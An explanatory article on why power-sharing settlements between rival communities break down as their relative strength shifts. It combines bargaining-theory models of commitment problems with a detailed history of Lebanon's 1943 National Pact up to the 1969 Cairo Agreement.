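# Power-sharing settlements that broke down when the balance of strength shifted

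## What is a power-sharing settlement, and what does it mean for strength to shift?

A power-sharing settlement is an agreement that guarantees rival groups shares of government office, parliamentary seats, armed forces or territory, with some means of enforcing those shares. Countries usually adopt one to end or prevent a civil war. The groups may be ethnic, religious or linguistic communities, or a government and the rebels it failed to defeat. Lebanon, Cyprus, Belgium, Bosnia, Burundi and Northern Ireland have all had such settlements.

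The usual argument for power-sharing settlements starts from a weakness of majority rule. Where people vote along ethnic lines, the party of the largest group can win every election, which *Ethnic Power Sharing* (Horowitz, 2014) describes as domination "seemingly in perpetuity". Guaranteed shares give the smaller groups something that an election cannot take away. But the shares suit the groups as they were at signing, and their relative size and military strength change over time.

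Scholars use the term "power-sharing" loosely. Bell (2018), in *Political Power-sharing and Inclusion*, finds it hard to define coherently because it covers political, territorial and military divisions of power. Hartzell and Mehler (2019), in *Power Sharing and Power Relations After Civil War*, add an economic kind, in which groups get control of wealth such as natural resources. The number of settlements depends on the definition, so any failure rate depends on which list is used. Sambanis (2020), in *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, compares several counts of the settlements that followed civil wars after 1945. One pair of researchers found nine, another found more than 30, and a third, whose data run to 2010, found 53.

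### Lijphart's four features

The best-known model comes from the Dutch political scientist Arend Lijphart, who called it consociational democracy. In his 1997 prize lecture, *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, Lijphart (1998) names four features that such systems share.

- **Grand coalition.** The government includes representatives of all the important groups. Austria had governments of this kind from 1945 to 1966.
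- **Group autonomy.** Each group runs its own affairs as far as possible. Belgium started down this road with constitutional amendments in 1970 that began a federation along language lines.
- **Proportionality.** Groups receive seats and public posts roughly in line with their size. Lebanon does this with parliamentary quotas for its religious communities, which makes it a confessional system.
- **Mutual veto.** Each group can block decisions on the matters most vital to it. Bosnia's communities have held vetoes since the Dayton Accords of 1995.

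Lijphart lists eleven countries that adopted such a system, from Canada in 1840 to South Africa in 1994. He argues that all but South Africa did so without copying anyone, and concludes that sharing power was the rational choice for leaders facing civil strife. But his list includes only countries that adopted power-sharing, which makes the logic look more compelling than it was. Horowitz counted 78 countries with serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010 and found that only about 20 adopted any form of interethnic power-sharing at the centre. Nine of those arrangements lasted more than five years.

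He explains this by arguing that majorities want majority rule and accept guarantees for minorities only when they are "momentarily weak", often after long violence. Once they recover, they may abandon the guarantees. If he is right, a shift in strength is likely after a settlement, because the majority was unusually weak when it signed.

The classic cases of power-sharing have a mixed record. Wolff and Cordell, in *Power Sharing*, credit Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and (so far) Belgium with long periods of stability, and contrast them with Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia. Horowitz says Malaysia never belonged among these cases, since it had no grand coalition, minority veto or proportionality. Lijphart (2002), in *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000*, concedes that nobody has defined the key concepts of consociational theory very precisely.

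### Sharing the spoils and sharing the power

Lijphart's features describe what a settlement looks like but don't explain why a stronger partner would stick to it. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) address this in their definition of power sharing in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*. In their account, a ruler and a challenger share power only if the deal divides the spoils of government, such as salaries, contracts and influence over policy, and also moves enough power to the challenger that the ruler would suffer real harm by going back on it. A deal that only divides the spoils is a "pure spoils transfer".

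Their example is the oil states of the Arabian Peninsula. In Saudi Arabia, citizens receive well-paid public-sector jobs and in return give up organising politically. The jobs are valuable, but they give citizens no way to punish a ruler who takes them away. By the same reasoning, two cabinets with the same division of seats can be quite different arrangements, depending on what each partner could do if the other cheated.

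Institutions can penalize a side that breaks a settlement. After 1688 the English Parliament voted budgets for one year at a time and controlled military funding, so the Crown could not pay for its government without Parliament's cooperation. But institutions only deter cheating if they are hard to override. When Sudan's military promised elections within 39 months of the 2019 change of regime, nothing forced it to keep the promise. Many countries that need a settlement also lack institutions that could enforce one.

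The alternative is to let the challenger keep its weapons. The Kurds of northern Iraq kept their own militia, the Peshmerga, which gave Baghdad more to lose by breaking its autonomy deals with them. The militia also helped the Kurds move towards de facto secession when the central government was weak after the wars of 1991 and 2003. Meng and colleagues call this a double-edged sword because the weapons that make a ruler's promise credible also make the challenger more dangerous.

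A deal can therefore pass their test when it is signed and fail it ten years later, even if its text never changes. If the challenger's militia withers, the deal changes from power-sharing to a transfer. Meng and colleagues wrote the test for dictatorships and suggest only tentatively that it may help explain democracies. Their account also has one ruler and one challenger, whereas many settlements join two sides that could each betray the other. The basic question of what a side would lose by reneging still seems to apply.

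The test also shows why a share of office is different from control of force. Hartzell and Mehler call the formal right to give orders *potestas* and command of the means of power *potentia*, and they think *potentia* probably matters more after a war. Some offices carry both, such as that of a defence minister, who appoints and moves troops and so can credibly threaten a coup. Paine warns that rivals can use powerful cabinet posts to overthrow the ruler who appointed them.

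### Fixed quotas and self-adjusting rules

A fixed quota is a share written into the settlement as a number or ratio, which stays the same even if population or votes change. A self-adjusting rule recalculates the shares from each new election or census. Sambanis reports a similar distinction by the political scientist William Nomikos, between settlements that assign positions independently of elections and settlements that let elections decide who holds them. In civil wars with two main parties, about three-quarters of peace negotiations led to the electoral kind.

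A community's share of seats can fall well behind its share of the population. Suppose two communities of equal size agree to split parliament equally, and one then grows by 3 percent a year and the other by 1 percent. After 30 years, the faster-growing community makes up about 64 percent of the population but still holds 50 percent of the seats. If the agreement had required a population count every ten years and a reallocation of seats to match, the gap would have reached about five percentage points before each correction.

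With a regular recount, the slower-growing community loses seats every decade. Scholars dispute whether this kind of rule lasts longer than one that fixes each group's share. A settlement can also combine the two by adjusting seats after each census but leaving the veto unchanged. A group with 20 percent of the population can then block as much as one with 45 percent.

### What can shift

Relative strength means what each side could expect to get if the settlement ended. It depends on at least four things, which can change independently.

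Population usually shifts more slowly than other kinds of strength. Births, deaths and migration take years to change the balance between communities, although a war can do it in months. Horowitz wrote in 2014 that Bosniaks were at least a large plurality of Bosnia's people and perhaps by then a majority.

Parties can gain or lose votes even when the makeup of the population doesn't change. In Malaysia the Chinese and Indian parties of the ruling coalition won 40 seats in 2004, 18 in 2008 and 11 in 2013, as their voters went over to the opposition. Constituency boundaries also affect how many seats a party's votes win. In 2013 the Malaysian opposition won more votes than the government but lost the election.

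Military capability can change much faster, and carrying out the settlement may itself change it. Rebels who hand in their weapons lose the leverage that won them their terms. Integration into the national army has less predictable effects. Hartzell and Mehler describe a 1996 agreement under which the Philippine army and police took in 7,500 former fighters, or their proxies, from the Moro National Liberation Front, a Muslim rebel movement. The merger increased the state's influence over Muslim communities. The rebel leaders also gained at first, because they could give the new posts to loyal commanders, but factional rivalries later eroded that gain.

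The fourth kind of strength is outside backing. The US government drafted the Dayton guarantees that Bosnia's Serbs and Croats had demanded, yet the accords fell out of favour with Western powers within a few years. That left Bosnia's minorities without international support if they resisted change. This could weaken them without any change in their numbers or arms. According to *Bumps in the road ahead*, recent power-sharing governments have often needed outside engagement to get through their crises.

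Formal shares of power can lag behind changes in population, votes, arms and foreign support. A formula tied to the census or to elections will catch up with population or votes at intervals, if someone holds the census and the election is fair. It is hard to imagine a workable formula that reassigns cabinet seats when a militia acquires artillery or a foreign patron loses interest. Such changes build up without any adjustment to the formal shares, and the two sides may not agree on how large they are.

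### How settlements end

There are roughly five ways for a settlement to end, and one country can go through several of them.

The mildest outcome is renegotiation. USIP's *Negotiations Continued* (2019) treats this as ordinary, since a peace agreement often begins another long round of bargaining. Lebanon's Taif Agreement of 1989 is an example. It promised to abolish political sectarianism but wrote into the constitution communal quotas that had previously rested on a verbal understanding (Rosiny 2015, *A Quarter Century of Transitory Power-Sharing*). South Africa's interim constitution of 1994 effectively put an expiry date on its minority guarantees. Horowitz thinks such expiry dates will stay rare, because a minority strong enough to demand guarantees will not normally agree to let them lapse.

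Austria and the Netherlands hardly needed to renegotiate. Secularisation and the growth of a white-collar middle class broke up their religious and class blocs, and much of the power-sharing ended as a result. Horowitz thinks this offers little reassurance to countries divided by ethnicity. Lijphart nearly agrees, concluding that ethnic and linguistic divisions need power-sharing for longer.

In preventive action, the declining party stages a coup, secedes or attacks first because it expects to be weaker later. According to the bargaining model of war, it cannot trust the rising party to keep the deal once that party is stronger. Meng and colleagues describe a model in which a new ruler starts out weak but will consolidate control unless somebody intervenes. Rival elites therefore have a reason to strike early, and the ruler has to share real power with them to prevent it.

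The rising party may also simply take what it wants. Horowitz's example is Cyprus, where the Greek Cypriot majority ended the 1960 arrangement within three years.

Hollowing out is a slower process, in which the institutions of shared government stay in place while one partner takes the real power. In Malaysia, the dominant Malay party influenced the drawing of constituencies so that Malay votes counted for more. After the riots of 1969, the Malay leadership brought more parties into the coalition, which diluted the Chinese share. The founding parties remained members throughout, but non-Malays lost their say over a great many central government decisions.

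Finally, a settlement can survive in form only. Sambanis notes that Cyprus's 1960 constitution is technically still in effect, although the island has been partitioned since 1974 and Turkish Cypriots have no place in the recognised government. A widely used dataset by Benjamin Graham, Michael Miller and Kaare Strøm codes formal rules whether or not anyone follows them, so it lists Cyprus from 1975 to 2010 as one of the best examples of inclusive power-sharing.

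Many settlements last even when the majority would like them to end. Of the five most complete consociational systems that Horowitz examines, only Cyprus's had broken down when he wrote. Those in Belgium, Bosnia, Burundi and Northern Ireland continued with varying degrees of immobilism, a deadlock in which vetoes and quotas stop a government from making decisions or reforms.

### Did the shift cause the breakdown?

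When a settlement collapses after a shift in strength, the shift may not be the cause. Power-sharing settlements fail often and early. Many of the roughly 20 on Horowitz's list collapsed immediately, never came into operation or lasted less than three years, too soon for birth rates to have had much effect. Some also last through large shifts. In Northern Ireland, more extreme parties displaced the moderates who had made the 1998 agreement, and the agreement held.

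A settlement can also cause the balance of strength to shift. Hartzell and Mehler stress that a settlement redistributes power by its nature, so it is difficult to tell whether peace lasted because of the terms or because of changes in the balance that the terms caused. A third factor, such as an economic collapse or a war next door, might weaken one side and wreck the settlement at the same time.

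Statistical studies have not resolved this. Sambanis argues that cross-country studies cannot identify the causal effect of power-sharing, because countries do not adopt it at random and researchers lack a valid way to correct for that. He also reran a prominent study of democratic survival with a different list of civil wars, and the estimated effects of power-sharing changed greatly.

For a single country, the better evidence is how soon after the change the deal broke, who broke it, and whether they had ever accepted it. This can be hard to judge, as in Cyprus. Horowitz presents the 1963 breakdown as a majority opting out once the balance had changed. But the settlement was only three years old, which is very little time for either community to outgrow the other, so if the balance did shift, it must have shifted in arms, organisation or foreign support. The balance may also have barely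 shifted, and the Greek Cypriots may have left an arrangement they had never wanted as soon as they thought they could.

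## Why would a shift in strength break a deal that both sides prefer to war?

War harms the winner as well as the loser. If one party to a settlement grows stronger, the two sides could in principle agree on new shares that match what each expects to get from a war, and avoid the fighting. Political scientists call the failure to reach such an agreement the inefficiency puzzle. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* set out the puzzle, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) turned part of Fearon's answer into a single condition about how far and how fast strength shifts. Both articles are mainly about states, but their reasoning also applies to groups inside a country if no court or army can force those groups to keep a bargain.

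Powell assumes that both sides know each other's strength and asks why they might fight anyway. He accepts that sides sometimes misjudge each other, as when a government underestimates a rebel army and offers it too little, so the rebels fight on. But he doubts that this explains long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. He cites Fearon's finding that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 at least ten.

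### The bargaining range

Suppose groups A and B are dividing something worth 1, such as control of the government. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war destroys a fraction d of its value. A can therefore expect p(1 − d) from a war, and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). A settlement that gives A a share q and B the rest is safe from both only if

p(1 − d) ≤ q ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

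The shares between these two limits make up the bargaining range. It is always d wide, so some deal is better for both sides than war whenever war destroys anything.

Suppose a fixed quota gives each group half, and a war would destroy a fifth of the value (d = 0.2). A change in A's chance of winning moves the range of shares that both sides prefer to war without changing the quota.

| A's chance of winning | Safe range for A's share | Who would rather fight than keep a half share |
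|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.56 to 0.76 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | Neither |
| 0.4 | 0.32 to 0.52 | Neither |
| 0.3 | 0.24 to 0.44 | B |

B prefers war once A's chance of winning falls below 0.375, because B can then expect more than half from fighting. The rising party breaks this settlement after the shift. The quota also holds through a bigger shift when war is more destructive. If war would destroy only a twentieth of the value, B would prefer to fight as soon as A's chance fell below about 0.47.

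But B doesn't need a war. When A's chance of winning is 0.3, both sides would do better under a new split of 35 to 65 than in a war. A quota that nobody can amend rules out the new split, but two groups that both stand to lose from war have good reason to amend it.

Some stakes are hard to split, such as a presidency. Fearon thought that indivisible stakes could explain a war in principle, though he doubted that they often did. Powell replies that the sides could avoid the destruction of war by drawing lots, with odds that match their chances of winning a war. But the loser of the draw could reject the result and fight anyway. Powell therefore sees indivisibility as another case of the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

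### Why the declining party may strike first

Renegotiation addresses B's complaint but worries A, because every future bargain will reflect A's future weakness. In a simple example, A and B divide a pie worth 1 in each of two periods. War would destroy a tenth of the value, and a war today would settle who gets the pie in both periods. A's chance of winning is 0.8 today and will be 0.3 tomorrow.

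If A fights today, it can expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole pie today, which is worth 1. Tomorrow B could expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 from a war and will not accept less, which leaves at most 0.37 for A. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.37 to A, less than the 1.44 it expects from war, so A fights.

Both sides would have preferred to war a deal that gave A 0.75 of the pie in each period. A would get 1.5 in total and B would get 0.5, which is more than the 0.36 B can expect from a war today. But tomorrow the deal would give B only 0.25, when it could expect 0.63 from fighting. A can foresee that B will then have a reason to break the deal, even if B means its promise today.

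In this example A, the declining party, breaks the deal by attacking before the shift. The attack might look senseless to an outsider, since A holds a generous share and B has done nothing wrong yet.

Whether the deal holds depends on how far A's strength is expected to fall. If A's chance of winning falls only to 0.5, B can expect 0.45 from a war tomorrow, so A can keep up to 0.55. Peace can then be worth 1.55 to A, more than the 1.44 it can expect from fighting now. If A's chance is expected to fall below about 0.38, A does better by fighting now.

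The example assumes that a war settles the dispute for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) object in *The Armed Peace* that the usual theory does not specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem. The objection seems fair for settlements between communities. A group that goes to war because it fears the other side's birth rate may win and still face the same neighbours, with the same birth rate, ten years later.

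### Size and speed

Powell states the general condition for a breakdown as follows, where B is the rising party:

δM_B(t+1) − M_B(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

M_A(t) and M_B(t) are what A and B could each secure by fighting at time t. V is the value of everything there is to divide, now and later, and δ is the weight the two sides put on the next period compared with this one. The left side of the inequality measures how much stronger B becomes from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what A and B save by not fighting. Bargaining breaks down if the shift in power is larger than the surplus.

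The two-period example has no discounting (δ = 1). B's expected payoff from war rises from 0.36 today to 0.63 tomorrow, and this increase of 0.27 is larger than the 0.2 saved by avoiding war today. If A's chance of winning falls only to 0.5, the increase is 0.09 and peace is possible.

Speed matters because a slow shift leaves time to compensate the declining party. Suppose the example has a third period, and a war settles all remaining periods. If A's chance of winning drops from 0.8 to 0.3 after the first period, fighting at once is worth 2.16 to A and peace is worth at most 1.74. If the chance drops to 0.55 and then to 0.3, peace can be worth 2.19, just enough for A to prefer it to fighting. A gets 2.19 by taking the whole pie in the first period, 0.82 of it in the second and 0.37 in the third.

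A power-sharing settlement could hardly follow that schedule, because it guarantees B a share from the start. In the two-period case where A's chance of winning falls only to 0.5, A needs at least 0.89 of today's pie to prefer peace. If the constitution guarantees B 30 percent today, A gets at most 0.70 today and 1.25 over both periods, so it fights. A guarantee meant to protect the weaker group can therefore give the stronger group a reason to attack before its strength declines.

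A longer future also means that smaller shifts can cause war. Suppose the periods go on forever, the sides value the future almost as much as the present, and A's chance of winning falls once and stays down. Powell shows that war then follows if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the size of the fall. With d = 0.1, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. The two-period example required a fall of about 42 points, because one period's pie could offset much of what A would lose.

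Powell's later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, shows that fighting becomes more likely in hard times, when there is less to hand over. This could explain why some settlements survive a slow shift in strength for years and then fail in an economic slump. Foreign aid can help by giving the rising party more to offer.

Powell also doubts that real shifts are often large enough to break a deal. A side that sees itself growing weaker can offset some of the loss by spending more on weapons, so even a large economic shock may barely change the military balance. In power-sharing settlements, differences in birth rates alone are therefore unlikely to trigger preventive action, while disarmament or the withdrawal of foreign troops is more likely to do so.

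### Minorities in new states

Fearon applied the same reasoning to ethnic groups in *Commitment Problems and the Spread of Ethnic Conflict* (1998). When a multi-ethnic state breaks up, a minority may end up in a new country governed by another group. At first the new state has a weak army and police force, so the minority has a reasonable chance of breaking away. The majority may offer it equal rights or autonomy. But the majority will soon build up its forces. A revolt will then be much less likely to succeed, and nothing will stop the majority from taking back its offer. A minority that expects this may fight straight away, even if it would happily live under the terms on offer. Fearon's main example was the Serbs of Croatia, who took up arms as Croatia moved to independence in 1991.

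In this model, the balance of strength shifts because of state-building, which any new government has to do. The minority can therefore fear a betrayal even if the majority isn't planning one. Rebels who must hand in their weapons under a peace agreement are in much the same position.

But most minorities in the countries that emerged from the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia did not rebel. The model can allow for this, because a minority's decision to fight depends on how much the majority would take away, how good the minority's chances of winning are now and how quickly they will fall. A small, scattered minority has little to gain from fighting early if it would lose at any date. But researchers usually have to estimate these factors after the event, which makes it easy to fit the model to whatever happened.

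### When the settlement itself shifts strength

The shift can also come from the settlement itself, because handing out ministries and army commands changes who would win a war. Paine (2024) models this problem in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*.

In the model, a ruler faces an opposition that is only sometimes strong enough to threaten a revolt. When the opposition is strong, the ruler can offer it a temporary payment or a permanent share of power. Temporary payments may not be enough, because the opposition knows they will stop when the threat fades. A permanent share solves that problem but also improves the opposition's chance of winning a later revolt, which is the effect in the paper's title.

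Suppose a ruler and an opposition are dividing something worth 1. A revolt would destroy a fifth of it, and the opposition would win with probability 0.3 if it had no share of power. A ruler who refuses to share and faces a revolt can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If he shares power, he has to leave the opposition what it could now expect from revolting. If sharing raises its chance of winning to 0.5, he keeps 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and prefers to share. If sharing raises its chance to 0.6, he keeps only 0.52, so he does better by refusing, even though sharing would have prevented the revolt.

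The commitment problem here is that the opposition can't bind itself not to use its new strength to demand more, even though both sides would gain if it could. Paine gives the example of Chad, where a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, vice presidency and defence ministry among the three main warring parties. The armies were supposed to merge, but before they did, the defence minister turned his troops on the government, and he had won by 1982.

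In Paine's basic model, a share of power is permanent once the ruler has granted it. In Powell's (2024) *Power sharing with weak institutions*, the elite can try to undermine the agreement, and institutions are weaker the more the elite gains from trying. Bargaining breaks down if institutions are too weak. If they are weak but still usable, the elite has to share more power than it would with strong ones. Paine (2024), in *A comment on Powell and formal models of power sharing*, takes this to mean that the commitment problem is deeper than earlier models assumed, because elites may block the promised reforms before they take effect.

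Together, these results imply that in countries with weak institutions, the opposition needs a larger share before it will trust the deal, but the ruler is less willing to grant a share that large.

Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour, in *Stabilizing Power Sharing*, model power sharing as a duel in which two players can share a prize or shoot at each other. A player who eliminates the other and survives takes the whole prize, but shooting damages it. Suppose there is one round, each player holds half the prize, and each shot has an even chance of hitting. Ignoring the damage, a player who shoots at someone who doesn't shoot back can expect 0.75 of the prize. If both shoot at once, each can expect only 0.375, which is worse than sharing. Brams and Kilgour find that simultaneous shooting, which also does more damage, makes the players more willing to share. By this logic, the most dangerous shift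 in strength is one that lets a side win before the other can respond.

Roessler and Ohls, in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, reach a similar conclusion about actual governments, mainly in sub-Saharan Africa. They argue that power-sharing sustains itself only when the ruling group and its rival could each credibly threaten to recapture the state if shut out of government. The ruler then accepts the risk of a coup by partners inside the government because the alternative is a civil war against them. The partners don't seize full control because the ruler's group could also fight its way back into power.

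Roessler and Ohls set a stricter condition for peace than the bargaining model, in which a group with a 10 percent chance of winning gets a small share and a lopsided balance is no obstacle to a deal. Their question is narrower: why would a ruler let a rival group into the central government at all? If they are right, a settlement is in danger once either side loses the ability to retake the capital, even if the shift is slow and everyone expected it, because the stronger partner could then push the weaker one out at little risk.

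### Can the parties bargain their way out?

One reply is that the sides can renegotiate in small steps. Fearon tested this in an unpublished 1996 paper, which Powell sets out in detail. Two states bargain over territory, and each piece of territory makes its holder stronger in the next round. Fearon shows that the two never fight as long as a small concession causes only a small change in strength, even though each concession leads to further demands. The rising state asks each time for exactly as much as the other will give up without a war.

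This avoids war but offers little comfort to the declining side, which keeps losing ground and never has a good moment to resist. A power-sharing settlement that followed the same course would look much like hollowing out.

The result fails if a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in strength. In Fearon's version, even a tiny jump can lead to war if the sides are patient enough. Powell thinks this depends on an odd feature of the model, that the losses from war become negligible for very patient states. If war always destroys a fraction d of the benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to cause war, or 25 percentage points when war would destroy a fifth. Seats in parliament can change hands a few at a time, but handing over the garrison in the capital may shift strength suddenly, as giving up the pass does.

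Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising party doesn't agree to rise less. In his two-period model, the sides can trade weapons and other sources of strength as well as territory, and war never happens, however large or fast the shift would have been. In the earlier example, B could give up enough arms to keep A's chance tomorrow at 0.5 instead of 0.3, and A would have no reason to attack. Chadefaux concludes that a shift in power cannot by itself explain war. Something must also have made it impossible or too difficult to negotiate over power.

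His historical examples include demilitarised zones and the Cuban missile crisis, which ended with a deal over the missiles themselves. In another, less encouraging example, the French prime minister ordered troops on 30 July 1914 to pull back ten kilometres along the German border, and Germany declared war on France four days later.

Chadefaux finds that these negotiations can fail if one side cares more about the future than the other, or if there are more than two parties. Domestic politics can also prevent a deal. Powell models a faction that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it settles. It may reject a deal that would benefit its whole side because a rival faction might get the gains.

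For power-sharing settlements, the bigger difficulty is that some kinds of strength can't be traded. A rising party can't hand over its birth rate or promise that its voters will stay divided. It could instead accept a permanent veto for the other side, but the veto would protect that side only as long as the institutions enforcing it worked. Arms such as artillery are easier to trade, though a group that gives up too many may in turn fear for its future.

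### Testing the commitment problem in a laboratory

Historical cases can't easily show whether the commitment problem causes wars, because fear, misjudgement and old grievances usually occur together. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tried to separate them in a laboratory. Volunteers played national leaders who had to divide a prize of 10 points, each worth 50 cents, and faced a new opponent after every round.

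The supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War* describes a game in which two countries start out equally strong. In the first stage, Country A proposes a division, and Country B can accept it or go to war. War would give each country 5 points minus 2 for fighting, leaving each with 3. In the second stage, A is stronger, so war would give A 7 points and B 3, again minus 2 each. A confirms its demand, and B can accept or fight.

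Quek varied whether A could change its demand between the stages. If it couldn't, A should ask for 7 points in the first stage. That leaves B with the 3 it could get by fighting, and the theory predicts peace. If A could change its demand, it should ask for 9 in the second stage, when B would get only 1 by fighting. B can foresee this, so the theory predicts that B will always fight in the first stage, when fighting would still get it 3.

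Quek found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. He also varied whether players knew each other's cost of war, which made no significant difference when power was shifting. That supports Powell's decision to set misjudgement aside.

The volunteers weren't political leaders, and they were playing for a few dollars. Quek suggests that the effect might be even stronger in a real crisis, because people with their lives at stake may be less trusting. But the experiment also rules out the main ways to avoid a fight, which real parties can at least try. A's first proposal takes effect only after the shift, so A cannot give B anything beforehand to make up for B's coming weakness. Nor can A give up any of its own future strength.

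In a later experiment on wars that arise from a shift in power, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminated war when the rising side made a large enough offer in the first stage. The prospect of a damaging war may therefore not be enough to protect a settlement if the rising party has little to give or won't give it in time.

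## Why did Lebanon's National Pact break down?

Lebanon's National Pact lasted from 1943 to 1975. Over those years the country's Muslim population grew faster than its Christian population, but the division of power between them hardly changed. Writers on power-sharing therefore often treat Lebanon as the main example of uneven population growth undoing a fixed quota. A second, much faster shift came in the Pact's last years, when Palestinian guerrillas built up an armed force inside Lebanon that the state could not control. Scholars still disagree about which shift caused the Pact to break down.

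### The bargain of 1943

France drew Lebanon's modern borders in 1920. It joined Mount Lebanon, the home of the Maronites (an Eastern Catholic community with old ties to France), to coastal cities and farming regions where most people were Muslim. Most Maronites wanted the new state, but many Sunni Muslim leaders demanded union with Syria instead.

The Maronite and Sunni positions both softened in the 1930s, according to the Lebanese political scientist el-Khazen in *The Communal Pact of National Identities* (1991). The Maronite patriarch quarrelled with the French over a tobacco monopoly and began receiving Syrian nationalists. The Syrians wanted their own treaty with France and lost interest in recovering the Lebanese coast, which left the Sunni leaders there without a backer. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 then made Britain the stronger power in the region. The British envoy, General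 Edward Spears, pushed for Lebanese independence harder than his own government wished.

In the summer of 1943 Bechara al-Khoury, a Maronite, and Riad al-Solh, a Sunni, reached the unwritten agreement now known as the National Pact. The U.S. Library of Congress, in *The National Pact*, summarises it as an exchange of promises. The Christians would stop seeking French protection and accept that Lebanon had an "Arab face". The Muslims would recognise Lebanon in its 1920 borders and give up union with Syria.

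After al-Khoury became president and al-Solh prime minister, custom reserved the presidency for a Maronite and the premiership for a Sunni. *Debating Lebanon's Power-Sharing Model* (Fakhoury, 2014) also includes the speaker of parliament, a post reserved for a Shia Muslim. That custom took longer to settle, and in 1946 a Greek Orthodox deputy defeated the Shia candidate for speaker. The offices were far from equal. The president appointed the prime minister and could dismiss him, and the army commander was by custom also a Maronite.

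Parliament had six Christian members for every five Muslims. The Druze, whose faith grew out of Shia Islam, counted as Muslims. The ratio was based on the 1932 census and on bargaining among politicians. Before the 1943 elections the interim president, Ayoub Thabet, decreed a chamber of 32 Christians and 22 Muslims, counting emigrants, most of whom were Christian. Muslim leaders protested, and the French removed him. Spears and the Egyptian leader Mustafa Nahhas then helped broker a chamber of 30 Christians and 25 Muslims. Later parliaments were larger but kept the ratio. ICPP (1980), a comparative survey of political parties, records that voters elected 99 members in 1960. Of these, 54 were Christian and 45 were Muslim.

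The founders hoped that these quotas would matter less as a national spirit grew, but they set no date or procedure for ending or revising them. El-Khazen thinks the founders mistook agreement among leaders for agreement among the communities, and wrongly expected conservative, pro-Western politicians to keep running the Arab world.

### The crisis of 1958 and Shihab's reforms

After the Suez war of 1956, Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, became a hero to Arab nationalists, including most Lebanese Muslims. Lebanon's president, Camille Chamoun, sided with the pro-Western Arab governments that Nasser opposed. Several powerful Lebanese politicians also lost their seats in the 1957 election and blamed Chamoun. In February 1958 Egypt and Syria merged into a single state under Nasser, and by May Chamoun's opponents were in armed revolt.

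American troops landed in July. The army commander, Fuad Shihab, who had kept his soldiers out of most of the fighting, replaced Chamoun as president. The crisis ended under the slogan "neither victor nor vanquished". Shihab kept Lebanon's foreign policy close to Nasser's, and the six-to-five ratio remained in place.

Population growth explains little of this. The government's estimate for 1956, reported by the U.S. Library of Congress, was that 54 percent of the population was Christian and 44 percent Muslim, almost exactly the ratio in parliament. The figures came from a welfare programme that tended to miss Muslims living far from Beirut, so the true Christian share was probably lower. Still, the Pact was only 15 years old, and births alone could not have moved the balance very far in that time. But Lebanon's Muslims had gained a powerful patron abroad, and the fighting stopped once the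 new president came to terms with him.

Shihab believed that the state's neglect of the poorer, mainly Muslim regions had fed the revolt. During his six-year term the government brought roads, water and electricity to villages in the south and the Bekaa valley, set up a central bank and a social security fund, and began to divide civil service posts equally between Christians and Muslims. This gave Muslims a larger share of state posts but did not change how parliamentary seats and the presidency were allocated. The reforms also depended on Shihab's own way of governing. After a small party, the Syrian Social Nationalists, tried to overthrow him at the end of 1961, he relied increasingly on military intelligence, which the old political families resented. Suleiman Frangieh, who became president in 1970 with their support, purged the intelligence service just as the Palestinian guerrillas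 were growing stronger.

### How far had the population shifted by 1975?

Nobody knows when Muslims became the majority. After the 1950s the government published population totals without a breakdown by community. The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft has used Lebanon as an example of population data that are "prey to political machinations", according to a Wilson Center account of her talk. Muslims had claimed to be the majority since the early 1970s, as HistoryCentral notes, but no official count could settle the claim.

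The government put the Christian share at 54 percent in 1956, and by about 2000 it was estimated at just under 40 percent of Lebanese living in the country. A straight line between the two estimates crosses 50 percent around 1968 and gives a rough figure of 47 or 48 percent for 1975. The real share could have been several points higher or lower. The 1956 estimate was probably too high, which would make the 1975 figure too high as well. However, Christian emigration during the war probably made the later decline steeper, which would make the 1975 figure too low.

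On that estimate, a proportional parliament in 1975 would have had about 47 Christian members out of 99, instead of 54, and Christians would have lost their majority. But the larger grievance was the presidency, which no Muslim could hold no matter how the population changed.

The Shia had the strongest complaint. They were the third-largest community in the 1932 census, and they had received the weakest of the three top offices. El-Khazen attributes this partly to the politics of 1943, when the Maronites and Sunnis each had foreign allies and a plan for Lebanon's future, while Shia leaders mostly wanted official recognition and a share of government posts. Landowning families continued to speak for the community and did little to improve its conditions.

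The old families' control over Lebanon's Shia weakened in the 1960s and 1970s. Greater Beirut grew from 450,000 people in 1960 to 1,250,000 in 1975, according to the U.S. Library of Congress. Many of the newcomers were poor Shia from the south and the Bekaa, whom the families found harder to control in the city. In 1974 Musa al-Sadr, an Iranian-born cleric, organised them into a mass movement called the Movement of the Deprived. El-Khazen describes Shia demands in these years as political demands expressed in social terms. The Shia had long been numerous, but because they were now organised, their strength grew faster than their numbers.

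The Shia would have been difficult to satisfy even if the Christians had agreed to a new census. The Sunnis also stood to lose from a larger Shia share, and when the Shia made their demands, the Sunnis produced their own list of demands.

### The Palestinian guerrillas and the war of 1975

After Israel's victory in the 1967 war, Palestinian guerrillas increasingly used southern Lebanon as a base for raids on Israel, which retaliated against Lebanese territory. The Lebanese army clashed with the guerrillas in 1969, and the Sunni prime minister, Rashid Karami, refused to back a crackdown. Lebanon had no working government for months. The crisis ended with the Cairo Agreement, in which the army commander accepted the guerrillas' right to operate from parts of Lebanon and to run the refugee camps.

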